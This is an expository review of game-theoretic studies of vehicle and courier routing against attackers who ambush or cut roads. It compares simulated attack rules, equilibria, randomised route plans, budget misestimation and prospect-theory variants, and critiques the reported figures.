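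Cambridge probably does so badly partly because it is small. Thirty units cover a much larger part of its road network than of London's, and a courier following an 11-hour London schedule there has to cross the same streets many times. Even randomly placed units make about half of the late deliveries critically late in Cambridge, compared with 3–7% in London. The comparison between cities therefore mixes the effects of street layout and size.

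The percentage of late deliveries that were critically late can also mislead, because it leaves out how many deliveries were late. In London, the betweenness attack made 70% of deliveries late under shortest-path routing, and 65% of those were critically late, so about 45% of all deliveries were critically late. An attack that made only 10% of deliveries late could have a higher critical share and still do much less damage.

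### Longer days, longer windows and more units

In Beijing, the betweenness attack lengthened the average tour from 4 hours to about 11 for couriers who follow shortest paths. These couriers don't change their routes, so the extra seven or so hours must come from ambushes. Each ambush adds 10 minutes, which makes about 42 ambushes per tour. The attacker has only 30 units, so the average courier must have met some of them more than once. These repeated crossings make tours more vulnerable than single trips.

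Avoiding central roads lengthened the Beijing tour further, to about 18 hours, while randomising kept it close to normal. In London, avoiding central roads led to fewer late deliveries under the betweenness attack than taking shortest paths, but it lengthened the tour, to about 24 hours in the worst case. An operator who pays drivers by the hour would therefore rank the two rules differently from one who refunds customers for late parcels.

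The operator could also promise a longer delivery window. In London, late deliveries began to fall only when the window was 75% longer, at 3.85 hours. Under the betweenness attack, the window had to be 250% longer, at 7.7 hours, before late deliveries fell to 10%. In Beijing, doubling the window to an hour began to help, but under the betweenness attack a very high share of deliveries were still late when the window was 250% longer. That is 1.75 hours, not the 2.5 hours that Shah and Nagaraja give. In most of the other cities, more than 60% of deliveries were still late under this attack when the window was tripled to 6.6 hours.

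In London, adding attack units made deliveries much later only under the betweenness and Botgrep rules, where late deliveries rose most between 10 and 30 units. In Beijing, four of the rules were already very effective with 5 to 10 units. The study used 30 units because that number covered the range in which the attacks became effective. It is not an estimate of what a real attacker would have, and the high failure rates depend on it.

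### Looking for equilibria

The method of adapting in rounds comes from Nagaraja and Anderson's *The topology of covert conflict*, which models a fight over a communication network. In each round, the attacker destroyed the ten best-connected nodes of a 400-node network, and the defender added new nodes and rearranged the links. After finding a good defence against this attack, Nagaraja and Anderson looked for a better attack against that defence, and so on. They warned that the process might never converge, because each defence might have its own specialised attack.

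In the courier game, Shah and Nagaraja report pure equilibria in three cities. The courier randomises in all three, while the attacker uses Botgrep in London, hierarchical modularity in Beijing and random placement in Boston. They report mixed equilibria for the other seven cities but don't give the probabilities.

The critical-delay figures support the claim that Botgrep attacks and randomised routes form an equilibrium in London. Against randomised routes, Botgrep's 30% is the highest of the nine attacks, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The planner doesn't either, because Botgrep's figure rises to 36% when routes avoid central roads and 46% when they follow shortest paths. The Beijing and Boston equilibria also hold on this measure.

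It is less clear that the London equilibrium holds for late deliveries, which the attacker's stated goal is to cause. Shah and Nagaraja write in one passage that avoiding central roads was the best defence against Botgrep, and in another that randomising gave fewer late deliveries. If the first passage is right, the courier would switch to avoiding central roads, so there is no equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium if the courier wants the shortest tour, because they report that randomising made tours longer under Botgrep than the other two rules did.

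The critical-delay figures also give pure equilibria in two cities where the study reports mixed ones. These are Botgrep against randomised routes in Birmingham (13%) and hierarchical modularity against randomised routes in Delhi (68%). The study may have found mixed equilibria there because it used all late deliveries, which it shows only in charts, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether a city has a pure equilibrium can therefore depend on how damage is measured.

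### Why a cycle isn't an equilibrium

For Edinburgh, Shah and Nagaraja describe a cycle. The attacker uses betweenness centrality, so the courier randomises. The attacker then switches to eigenvector centrality, the courier starts avoiding central roads, and the attacker returns to betweenness. They call this stable cycle a Nash equilibrium, but in a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here one of them always can, so none of these pairs of rules is an equilibrium. The minimax theorem guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the finding that equilibria exist in every city needs no simulation.

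Finding the mixture requires solving the game. These are the critical-delay figures for Edinburgh:

| | Courier avoids central roads | Courier randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 82 | 1 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0 | 66 |
| Botgrep | 48 | 44 |

If each stage of the cycle lasts equally long, the attacker averages about 37%. An attacker who always used Botgrep against the same courier would get 46%. Botgrep never appears in the cycle because it is the best attack only against a courier who mixes routing rules, never against one who uses a single rule. Players who always respond to the opponent's last move will therefore never find it, but players using the method of successive averages would, because they respond to the average of all past moves.

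In the equilibrium for these figures, the attacker uses Botgrep 94% of the time and eigenvector centrality 6%. The courier randomises on 69% of tours and avoids central roads on the other 31%. Solving the same table for the four other cities without a pure equilibrium gives these results, with the equilibrium value next to the worst case for the best single routing rule:

| City | Attacker | Courier | Value | Best single rule |
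|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Botgrep 94%, eigenvector centrality 6% | Randomises 92%, shortest path 8% | 73 | 77 |
| Cambridge | Botgrep 61%, hierarchical modularity 39% | Randomises 67%, avoids central roads 33% | 87 | 89 |
| Chicago | Betweenness 53%, Botgrep 47% | Avoids central roads 73%, randomises 27% | 30 | 34 |
| Edinburgh | Botgrep 94%, eigenvector centrality 6% | Randomises 69%, avoids central roads 31% | 45 | 66 |
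| Glasgow | Hierarchical modularity 81%, betweenness 19% | Randomises 56%, avoids central roads 44% | 42 | 52 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because averaging critical shares is correct only if every pairing makes the same number of deliveries late. They still suggest that randomising is the best of the three rules, since it gets the largest weight in nine of the ten cities. By these numbers, mixing the rules cuts the courier's worst case by about a third in Edinburgh but hardly changes it in Cambridge.

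### What a game with 27 pairings leaves out

Simulating a few strategies and then solving the resulting table is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) review more than twenty years of this work in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. A player's regret is the most they could gain by switching strategy while the other player doesn't. Checking that a pair of rules in the courier table has zero regret takes ten comparisons, with eight other attacks and two other routing rules. In the full game, the same check requires a search over all routes and all sets of 30 roads.

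None of the nine rules has the attacker run the couriers' routing program thousands of times, count how often each road comes up and cover the 30 most used. An attacker who knows that couriers randomise their routes could do this, and if the attacker guesses correctly where the customers are, no other set of 30 roads causes more delay on average. The results for randomised routes are therefore probably too favourable to the courier.

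The courier's list has a similar gap. Except for random placement, the attacks are calculated from a map that the courier also has. A courier who expects the betweenness attack can work out which roads it covers, add 10 minutes to each and take the quickest route. The stops already have delivery times, and if their order is fixed, the courier only has to calculate the shortest path for each leg. No other routing rule has a lower average time against that attack, but the study's couriers can't use it.

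The values in the table are neither upper nor lower bounds on the value of the full game, because a better attack would raise it and a better routing rule would lower it. Shah and Nagaraja describe their results as a lower bound on the attacker's success, since congestion would make more deliveries late. This may be right for a courier who keeps to one of the three rules, but it is wrong for an operator who can choose any route. Because such an operator might find a better route, the results also don't establish that the attacker has the advantage in general. The weakness of shortest-path routing is a firmer result, because a better attack could only make that routing perform worse.

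Other studies give some idea of how much a short list can miss. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), the attacker feeds false traffic data to drivers, and another player tries to detect it. Training both sides against each other produced an attack that was 11–22% more effective than the best ready-made attack on three small networks. The game is different and the networks are much smaller than London, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, found that strategies with low regret within a limited set of strategies could have high regret in the full game.

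The restricted game is still informative if real players follow the rules on the list. Wellman and colleagues make this point about auctions, and it also applies to couriers. Many routing programs look for shortest paths, and an attacker with only a street map might well use betweenness. The equilibria then show which of these rules players would keep using if they could switch only among them. They are less useful for deciding what an operator should do against an attacker who can invent new rules.

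In their conclusion, Shah and Nagaraja say they showed that finding the best attack is NP-hard, but the paper contains no proof. Whether the claim is true depends on the payoff. If the attacker wants to maximise total delay, they can find the best attack by sorting the roads by use. If the attacker wants to make as many deliveries late as possible, and a single ambush makes a courier late, the problem is NP-hard, as it was for the checkpoints that Jain and colleagues studied.

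Even so, hardness is a weak reason to rely on the nine rules. When one ambush is enough to make a courier late, an attacker who repeatedly adds the road that catches the most couriers not yet caught is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible result. The guarantee fails when several ambushes are needed, but the method would still have been a natural tenth rule to test.

### Later studies

Research on road and transport networks has continued to find that betweenness is a good guide for an attacker. *Role of spatial embedding and planarity in shaping the topology* (2025) found that removing the streets with the highest betweenness broke apart the street networks of several Indian cities after a loss of only 10% of the streets. The networks were about as fragile as a tree, which splits in two when any one street is removed. Removing 10% of the streets is a much larger attack than 30 units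 in a big city, and the study measures whether the network stays connected, which it always does in the courier simulations.

Cicchini, Caridi and Ermann (2024), in *Robustness of the public transport network against attacks on its routes*, removed whole bus lines from a model of Buenos Aires. The two most effective ways of choosing lines were by betweenness, which split the network into parts of similar size, and by calculating at each step which line's removal would do the most harm. Neither study models passengers or drivers who adapt to outwit the attacker, so they test the attacks but not the equilibria.

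An operator can also respond to delays by adding vehicles. In *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop*, Francos, Garces and Gil (2025) study a taxi fleet in which some vehicles cause delays, up to a fixed limit on each pickup and drop-off. They call a routing policy stable if the queue of unserved requests doesn't grow without limit. With honest drivers, a sufficient fleet size is the average number of new requests per minute times the longest expected time to serve one. If two requests arrive per minute and each takes 15 minutes to serve, 30 taxis are enough.

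If too many drivers cause delays, a fleet that was large enough becomes too small. Francos and colleagues derive the share of such drivers at which this happens and a fleet size that restores stability. In simulations with San Francisco taxi data, they could sometimes restore it by adding fewer honest drivers than there were dishonest ones. The same reasoning suggests that if the Beijing attack lengthens tours from 4 hours to 11, the operator needs almost three times as many courier hours for the same deliveries, assuming that the extra vehicles are ambushed as often as the old ones.

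Bigdeli, Mirdamadi and colleagues (2023) study tours in *Robust Vehicle Routing Problem in the Presence of a Proactive Attacker*. As in Xu's vehicle routing problem, each road has a known probability of stopping the vehicle. The planner either minimises cost while keeping the chance of success above a set level, or maximises that chance within a cost limit. In their tests, safer plans cost more and shorter routes succeeded less often.

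Despite the title, the attacker in this model doesn't react to the vehicles' routes. In London, by contrast, randomising is only a partial defence because the attacker switches from betweenness to Botgrep. Černý and colleagues let both sides adapt and use the double oracle to compute equilibria over routes on real maps, but only for paths between two points, not whole tours.

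## How much does a randomised route gain on real road maps?

In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer use real road maps. The operator may take any path and the attacker may cover any set of edges within the budget, instead of choosing from short lists of rules as in the courier simulations. At the largest budget they tested, their random plans got the vehicle through on 29% to 71% of trips, compared with 1.6% to 8% for the fastest fixed routes. Part of this gap comes from how they made the comparison.

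Boidot and colleagues had already computed a random plan for the streets of Monaco. It used the whole network but favoured fast roads, because they assumed that an ambush does more harm where vehicles move slowly. They didn't compare it with a fixed route.

### Three trips

The game has one vehicle with one destination and the additive payoff, with a penalty of 3 on attacked bridges and 1 on other attacked edges. Bridges are the edges that OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, tags as such, including some elevated roads. The study covers two trips in Southern California and one in eastern Ukraine:

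| Trip | Nodes | Edges | Edges on the fastest route | Bridges among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast (Miramar to Carlsbad) | 10,440 | 28,316 | 54 | 15 |
| Desert (Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad) | 56,410 | 158,676 | 370 | 34 |
| Ukraine (Kramatorsk to Niu-York) | 5,730 | 18,110 | 155 | 4 |

The attack budget ranges from 1 to 6 units. Attacking an edge requires more units the closer the edge is to either end of the trip, from about 1 unit to about 2 more than the whole budget, so the attacker can never reach the roads right next to the start and the destination. The top of this range rises with the budget. An edge in the middle of the range requires about 2 units when the budget is 1 and about 4 when it is 6, so the attacker can do less than six times as much with a budget of 6 as with a budget of 1.

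Černý and colleagues solve the games with the double oracle algorithm, using a shortest-path search for the operator and a knapsack program for the attacker. The algorithm stops when the equilibrium gap is at most 0.1, a tenth of the penalty on an ordinary road. The Ukrainian games took 1.2 to 2.7 seconds and 19 to 49 rounds, the coastal games 2.4 to 8.8 seconds and 37 to 99 rounds, and the desert games 20 to 84 seconds and 53 to 140 rounds. Since each round adds at most one path, the operator never needed more than about 140 paths, even on a map with 158,676 edges. These times are short enough for planning a trip on the day, even with the researchers' own unoptimised code for the path search.

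### The chance of getting through

The study judges the plans by throughput, the probability that the vehicle arrives, with the same survival chances as before (0.8 on an attacked ordinary road, 0.5 on an attacked bridge). With a budget of 6, the results are:

| Trip | Fastest route | Attack-aware fixed route | Random plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 3.1% | 10% | 70% |
| Desert | 1.6% | 1.6% | 29% |
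| Ukraine | 8% | 20.5% | 71% |

The attack-aware route is a fixed route designed to limit attacks on bridges. On the coast, the attacker can attack five bridges on the fastest route, which leaves a throughput of 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 3.1%. On the attack-aware route, the same budget covers three bridges and one ordinary road, which leaves 0.5<sup>3</sup> × 0.8, or 10%. In the desert, the attacker can attack six bridges on the fastest route, and no fixed route does better. In Ukraine, the attacks fall on three bridges and two ordinary roads on the fastest route, compared with one bridge and four ordinary roads on the attack-aware route.

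The random plan helps because the attacker has to spread the units over many routes, so most units are on roads that the vehicle doesn't use that day. On the coast, when the attacker had a budget of 6, the vehicle still met an attack on 86% of trips, but it almost never met more than one per trip.

That last figure doesn't fit the 70% in the table. If 14% of trips meet no attack and 86% meet one attacked bridge, the throughput is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5, or 57%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the desert, instead of the reported 29%, and about 75% for Ukraine, instead of 71%. The study doesn't explain these differences. Its description of the Ukrainian results also doesn't quite match its figures. It says the chance of avoiding every attack is above one half at all budgets, but the figure for a budget of 5 is 49%. It also says the attacker can achieve at most one ordinary attack and one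 bridge attack, but at a budget of 6 about 12% of trips meet three or four ordinary attacks. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the plans.

### Why bottlenecks limit the gain

The desert map has more than five times as many edges as the coastal one, but the random plan does much worse there because the road network is sparse and a few exposed highways connect the towns. The plan's performance depends on how many separate routes there are through the narrowest part of the network.

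Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, prove for junctions what Calinescu and colleagues found for network links. If an ambush does the same harm everywhere, the vehicle meets a single ambush with probability 1/κ, where κ is the smallest number of junctions whose removal cuts the start off from the destination. In one of the paper's examples, the start leads to three junctions, which lead to two more, and then to the destination. The probability is 1/2, and adding a fourth junction to the first three wouldn't change it. For a vehicle in open country, the value of the game depends on the length of the shortest line separating the start from the destination, relative to the attacker's reach.

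With k ambushes, where k is at most κ, the vehicle meets k/κ of them per trip on average. The desert results resemble those expected for a network with κ = 2. The vehicle meets an attacked bridge on half of its trips when the budget is 1, and on 99% of them when the budget is 2. With budgets of 3 and 4, it almost always meets one attacked bridge and also one or two attacked ordinary roads. With a budget of 6, it meets at least one attacked bridge on every trip and two on 83% of trips.

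On the coast, the vehicle meets an attacked bridge on 17%, 33% and 50% of trips when the attacker's budget is 1, 2 and 3. These rates are close to 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which we would expect if the attacker chose among six similar crossings. In Ukraine, the rate is 25% with a budget of 1, which suggests four similar crossings. The match is rough because the game also includes travel costs and unequal attack costs.

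### Planning for the wrong budget

The operator rarely knows the attacker's budget. In the two-route example with a shared bridge at the start, an operator who expects a budget of one unit always takes route A. If the attacker has two units, the trip takes 30 minutes instead of 26 with the right plan. An operator who expects two units tosses a coin between the routes, and if the attacker has only one, the trip takes 21 minutes instead of 20. In this example, underestimating the budget adds more time than overestimating it.

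When delays add up and all edges take the same resources to attack, there is a general limit on the loss. Let V<sub>0</sub> be the shortest possible trip without attacks and V<sub>k</sub> the value of the game with k units. If the operator plans for j units, with j at least 1, and the attacker has k, then

$$\text{expected trip} - V_0 \;\le\; \max\!\left(\frac{j}{k},\frac{k}{j}\right)\,(V_k - V_0).$$

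An operator may plan for j attack units when the attacker has k. If j is larger than k, the plan's guarantee V<sub>j</sub> still holds, because an attacker with fewer units can't do more harm. V<sub>j</sub> is also at most j/k times V<sub>k</sub>, because each extra unit adds no more delay than the one before it. If j is smaller than k, the k most damaging edges together cause at most k/j times as much delay as the j most damaging ones. So an operator who mistakes two units for one, or one for two, at most doubles the extra time. This limit doesn't apply to an operator who plans for no attack.

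Other games have no such limit on the proportional loss. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) studies a guard on a network who hears an alarm when an attack begins and decides where to go. If the guard misjudges the number of attacks by one, in either direction, the guard can lose almost everything that a correct guess would have saved. Suppose the guard stands in the middle of several targets, one of them slightly more valuable than the rest. A guard who expects one attack too many waits for it in case it hits the best target, and saves nothing. A route operator commits to a plan before the trip, so never has to decide whether to wait.

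Černý and colleagues tested each random plan against attackers with other budgets. These are some of the throughputs:

| Trip | True budget | Planned for 1 | Planned for the true budget | Planned for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Coast | 3 | 55% | 85% | 57% |
| Coast | 6 | 38% | 70% | 70% |
| Desert | 1 | 75% | 75% | 64% |
| Desert | 3 | 41% | 38% | 35% |
| Desert | 6 | 26% | 29% | 29% |
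| Ukraine | 1 | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Ukraine | 3 | 78% | 89% | 74% |
| Ukraine | 6 | 42% | 71% | 71% |

An operator who expects an attacker budget of 1 and meets one of 6 loses about 30 percentage points of throughput on the coast and in Ukraine, but only 3 in the desert, where bottlenecks leave little choice of route. Overestimating the budget loses little throughput when the true budget is 1, but it can lose more when the true budget is higher. On the coast, planning for 6 when the budget is 3 lowers throughput from 85% to 57%, about as much as planning for 1 does.

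### Penalties and survival

In 7 of the 18 combinations of trip and true budget, a plan made for the wrong budget gets through more often than the plan made for the right one. Five of these differences are only one or two percentage points, but in Ukraine, against a budget of 6, the plan for a budget of 5 gets through 80% of the time and the right plan 71%. In the desert, against a budget of 3, the plan for 2 gets through 50% of the time and the right plan 38%. This can happen because the players were not playing for throughput. If they had been, the right plan would have had the best guarantee, apart from the small stopping gap.

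The players were optimising the sum of travel costs and penalties, however, whereas throughput leaves out travel costs and multiplies survival probabilities. This difference matters when the players randomise. On the coast at a budget of 6, the vehicle meets one attacked bridge on 86% of trips, for an average penalty of about 2.6, and 57% of vehicles get through. An attack that hit three bridges on 29% of trips and none on the others would have about the same average penalty but let 75% through. An attacker who maximises penalties is indifferent between the two, so throughput depends partly on which one the algorithm finds.

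The comparison is probably too favourable to the random plan, because the attacker in the tests maximises penalties rather than minimising throughput. On a fixed route the two attacks are nearly the same, but against a random plan they can differ, and an attacker who cared only about stopping the vehicle might do better. The 57% on the coast already suggests that the plan can't guarantee 70%. An operator who optimised throughput directly might also find a better plan, so the reported figures don't give the value of a game played for throughput.

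The study also assumes that the attacker knows the fixed routes exactly. This is reasonable for a trip that the vehicle makes every week, but on a first trip the attacker might know nothing about the route, and the fastest one would then do much better than 3%. The results show how much the planner loses by being predictable, but not how much of the gain comes from solving the game, because the study doesn't test a simpler random plan, such as picking one of several fast routes at random. The results also don't show how much longer the random routes take.

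The model also treats all bridges as equally dangerous, and all other roads as equally dangerous, whether an edge is 50 metres long or several kilometres. If the map splits one elevated highway into five edges, the attacker can attack it five times, so the throughput of the fastest route depends partly on how volunteers drew the map. Černý and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the models of both players.

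### Deliveries by several vehicles

An earlier study, *Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024), does compare the equilibrium with a simpler way of randomising. The planner routes several trucks, trains and planes together, over a series of time steps, to carry goods from supply points to places that need them. Each vehicle has its own capacity and usable edges, and can leave goods at warehouses for another vehicle to collect. The attacker removes edges within a budget, and a vehicle that tries to cross a removed edge is lost with its load.

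The operator chooses the routes before seeing the attack and the loads after seeing it, so a truck that is about to be lost can still carry goods on the earlier part of its route. The payoff, which the operator maximises, is the amount of demand met by the end. Goods count only in complete sets, so a place that needs 3 units of A and 2 of B, and receives 3 of A and 1 of B, has half its demand met.

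This game is much harder than the one with a single path. Finding an equilibrium is NP-hard even if the attacker can do nothing useful, because coordinating the vehicles is already hard. The proof turns Boolean satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every statement in a list is true, into a delivery problem. One truck's path sets the value of every variable. Each statement has a small vehicle that can meet the truck only where one of those values makes the statement true. All the goods arrive only if the satisfiability problem has a solution.

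Černý, Ling and colleagues also use a double oracle, with an integer program for each side's best response. They usually stop the operator's program after 5 seconds and use the best plan found so far, but they run it to the end occasionally and always before finishing, as the stopping test requires. The maps are small. The random test grids have 25 to 49 nodes, with two trucks that start in opposite corners. The games were easiest to solve when the attacker had a budget of 1, and a budget of 4 lets the attacker cut off both trucks completely.

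The first larger test uses a map of the southern United Kingdom from a video game, with two trains, two trucks and an attacker who can remove two edges. At equilibrium the operator mixes four plans and meets a demand of 9.26, compared with 31.7 when there is no attacker. One train makes the same trip in all four plans, so the attacker could stop it every time by removing one edge. But the attacker leaves it alone on 7 out of 18 days, because it carries a single load over a long distance and the other vehicles can deliver more in the same time. In one plan a truck takes a long detour to avoid sharing an edge with a train.

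The second test has 17 railway stations in the region between Mariupol and Rostov-on-Don, with one train, one truck and one plane. The best plan without an attacker meets a demand of 1.60, but an attacker who knows the plan can reduce this to zero by removing two edges. The equilibrium guarantees 1.04, or 65% of the demand met without an attacker.

Both tests also show what happens when the operator plans for the wrong budget:

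| Map | Budget planned for | True budget 0 | True budget 1 | True budget 2 | True budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | 31.7 | 8.33 | 0 | – |
| UK | 1 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 6.67 | – |
| UK | 2 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 9.26 | – |
| Ukraine | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ukraine | 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Ukraine | 2 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Ukraine | 3 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The plan for the true budget is best or tied for best in every column, and every plan does worse as the true budget rises. The players here optimise the quantity that the tests measure, unlike in the route-planning study. If the operator expects at least one attack, underestimating the budget by one unit loses 25% to 28% of the achievable deliveries, while overestimating it by one loses 5% to 7%. If there is no attacker, overestimating loses more on the UK map, where planning for two attacks gives up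 about a quarter of the deliveries.

In the simpler random method, the planner looks for several delivery plans that would each do well without an attacker and that share as few edges as possible, then picks one with equal probability each time. The attacker knows the list and responds optimally. On the UK map, the best of 15 versions met a demand of 4.29, less than half of the equilibrium's 9.26. In Ukraine, the best of 20 versions reached 0.73, about 70% of the equilibrium's 1.04. The plan that ignores the attacker delivers nothing on either map. Even crude randomising therefore recovers a good part of the loss, but solving the game adds a lot more on these two maps. The equilibrium's advantage doesn't come from mixing more plans, since it needs only four on the UK map, where the simple method mixed up to seven.

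## What if the two sides are not exact opponents or misjudge the risks?

So far we have assumed that the attacker wants exactly what the operator wants to avoid, that both sides judge the risks correctly, and that each trip is a separate contest. We can test these assumptions on the two-route example, where route A takes 10 minutes, route B takes 12 and an attack adds 10.

### Attacks that cost something

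Suppose an attack uses resources that the attacker values as much as six minutes of delay, and the attacker can choose not to attack. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the operator doesn't receive those resources.

If the operator chooses between the roads by tossing a coin, an attack on either road causes an average delay of five minutes. That is less than the attack's cost of six, so the attacker does not attack. But then the operator would rather take A every day, and attacking A would gain the attacker 10 minutes, which is more than the cost. In equilibrium, the operator takes A with probability 0.6, so the average delay from an attack there equals its cost. The attacker attacks A on 20% of days and never attacks B, so both roads take 12 minutes on average.

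| Cost of an attack, in minutes | Operator takes A | Attacker covers A | Attacker covers B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16 |
| k, between 5 and 10 | k/10 | 0.2 | 0 | 12 |
| More than 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An attacker who values each minute of delay twice as highly acts as if attacks cost half as much. When an attack costs six, this attacker acts as if it cost three, and the average trip is again 16 minutes.

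### When the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one

Two games are strategically equivalent if they have the same equilibria. We can multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the other player's choice, without changing any best response. In the example, we add the normal travel time to the attacker's payoff, as before, and subtract the cost of the attack from the operator's cost, since only the attacker affects it. Both players then care about the same number, the trip time minus the cost of the attack:

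| | Attacker covers A | Attacker covers B | Attacker stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes A | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Operator takes B | 6 | 16 | 12 |

This zero-sum game has the equilibrium described above, and its value is 10.8 minutes. The real trip still averages 12 minutes. The 1.2-minute difference is the attacker's average daily effort, measured in minutes.

*Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (Dahan and Amin, 2016) applies the same method to shipments of goods. The operator earns p<sub>1</sub> for each tonne that arrives and pays for transport whether or not the goods arrive. The attacker can close any set of edges, earns p<sub>2</sub> for each tonne lost, and pays 1 for each tonne of capacity closed. On a single edge, the game becomes an older model of a subway passenger who may dodge the fare and an inspector who may check tickets.

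Let α be the cost of moving a tonne along the cheapest path, and assume that the largest possible flow can travel entirely on paths that cost α. There are three cases:

- If p<sub>1</sub> is less than α, the operator sends nothing and the attacker does nothing.
- If p<sub>1</sub> is more than α but p<sub>2</sub> is less than 1, the operator sends as much as possible and the attacker does nothing.
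- If p<sub>1</sub> is more than α and p<sub>2</sub> is more than 1, both must randomise. In one equilibrium, the operator sends the largest flow with probability 1/p<sub>2</sub> and otherwise nothing. The attacker closes a smallest cut with probability 1 − α/p<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose the network can carry 3 tonnes, transport costs 3 a tonne, goods are worth 6 a tonne on arrival, and p<sub>2</sub> is 2. The operator ships on half of days, the attacker closes the cut on half, and an average of 0.75 tonnes arrives. If the goods become worth 12 a tonne, the attacker closes the cut on three-quarters of days and only 0.375 tonnes arrives on average. The attacker has to attack more often because otherwise the operator would ship every day. In both cases each side's average profit is zero, as it is in every equilibrium of this kind.

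The formulas depend on the assumption about cheap paths. *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (Dahan and Amin, 2015) gives an example in which the maximum flow uses two paths that cost 4 a tonne, while a path through the middle costs 3. If the goods are worth between 3 and 4 a tonne, the operator uses only the middle path and the attacker closes its middle edge, which isn't a minimum cut. The game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one, because that equivalence doesn't depend on the assumption.

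In the intrusion game of Lin and colleagues, a defender places sensors and an intruder chooses routes to one or more targets. The two may value the same target differently. Let Δ<sub>D</sub>(t) be how much better off the defender is when an attack on target t is detected, and Δ<sub>A</sub>(t) how much worse off the intruder is. If the ratio Δ<sub>D</sub>(t)/Δ<sub>A</sub>(t) is the same number λ for every target, then

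$$U_D + \lambda U_A = C(a),$$

where U<sub>D</sub> and U<sub>A</sub> are the two payoffs and C(a) depends only on the intruder's choice a. Moving a sensor therefore helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other, after rescaling, and the game is strategically zero-sum. For example, detection might be worth 6 to the defender and cost the intruder 3 at a depot, and be worth 20 and cost 10 at a power station. If it cost the intruder only 5 at the power station, the condition would fail.

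This condition isn't needed if the intruder attacks at most one target at a time. In equilibrium, the intruder still gets the lowest payoff the defender can hold them to, because how often the intruder attacks a target can offset a difference in stakes there. When one attack includes several targets, these adjustments may not combine into a valid plan.

In a game that is equivalent to a zero-sum game, one side may still gain by announcing its probabilities first, which can't happen in a true zero-sum game. The operator gains this way in the example with an attack cost of six. If the operator commits to taking A on 60% of days, or slightly less, the attacker has no reason to attack, and the trip averages 10.8 minutes instead of 12. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a constant ratio, the defender's gain from moving first is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of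 C(a). The gain is zero if the payoffs themselves, and not just their differences, are in proportion.

Equilibria of equivalent games can also have different payoffs. If an attack costs exactly five minutes, the example has equilibria whose average trip times range from 12 to 16 minutes.

### Players who misjudge times and chances

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people in experiments judge risky choices. People compare outcomes with a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and distort probabilities. For a delivery, the reference point R could be the promised time. Sanjab and colleagues, in their 2019 drone model, give a delivery time T the score

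$$v(T)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,(T-R)^{\beta} & \text{if } T>R,\\ -(R-T)^{\beta} & \text{if } T\le R,\end{cases}$$

and the operator wants a low score. The loss multiplier λ is usually above 1. The exponent β is below 1, so the tenth minute of lateness matters less than the first. A probability η counts as

$$\omega(\eta)=\frac{\eta^{\gamma}}{\left(\eta^{\gamma}+(1-\eta)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

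With γ = 1 there is no distortion. With γ = 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 8% and a 90% chance as about 59%. The theory is called cumulative because it distorts the chance of doing at least as badly, or at least as well, as a given outcome, instead of the chance of each outcome separately.

Take the drone from the earlier example, with a 30-minute trip and a danger point at minute 12 where half of all attacks succeed. If the replacement flies safely, the delivery takes 30 or 48 minutes, or 39 on average. Suppose there is also a safe route of 38 minutes, which is better on average. With λ = 2.5, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the scores are:

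| Promised time | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| 40 minutes | −1.5 | 1.7 |

An operator who has promised to arrive within 20 minutes will be late on either route, and so takes the risky one. If the promise is 40 minutes, the same operator takes the safe route.

The attacker counts late deliveries as gains and has its own reference point and distortions, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In the 2017 version by Sanjab and colleagues, each player guards against the worst case in its own table of scores. The resulting pair of plans isn't generally an equilibrium.

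Their simulations use a network of eight danger points and 18 routes, with a promised delivery time of 30 minutes. When γ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected delivery time rises by 11%. At γ = 0.1, the operator perceives attack success chances of 20% and 80% as 35% and 42%, so all routes look about equally risky and the operator takes the shortest one 94% of the time. Raising the loss multiplier from 1 to 10 makes the operator more afraid of being late and raises the probability of taking the shortest route from 0.51 to 0.81. The operator takes more risks as a result, and the expected delivery time exceeds the promised 30 minutes.

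The 2019 simulations use a similar network in which every attempt can be hit. With rational players, the expected time is about 23 in the model's units. When both players follow prospect theory, it is 7.5% lower if the target is 15 and 14.4% higher if the target is 30. A low target makes the operator take the shortest route, but it also makes the attacker cautious. The attacker then guards the last three danger points, one of which every route must pass, instead of concentrating on the shortest route. The operator meets the target only when it is 30 or more, but if both players were rational, the operator would also meet a target of 25.

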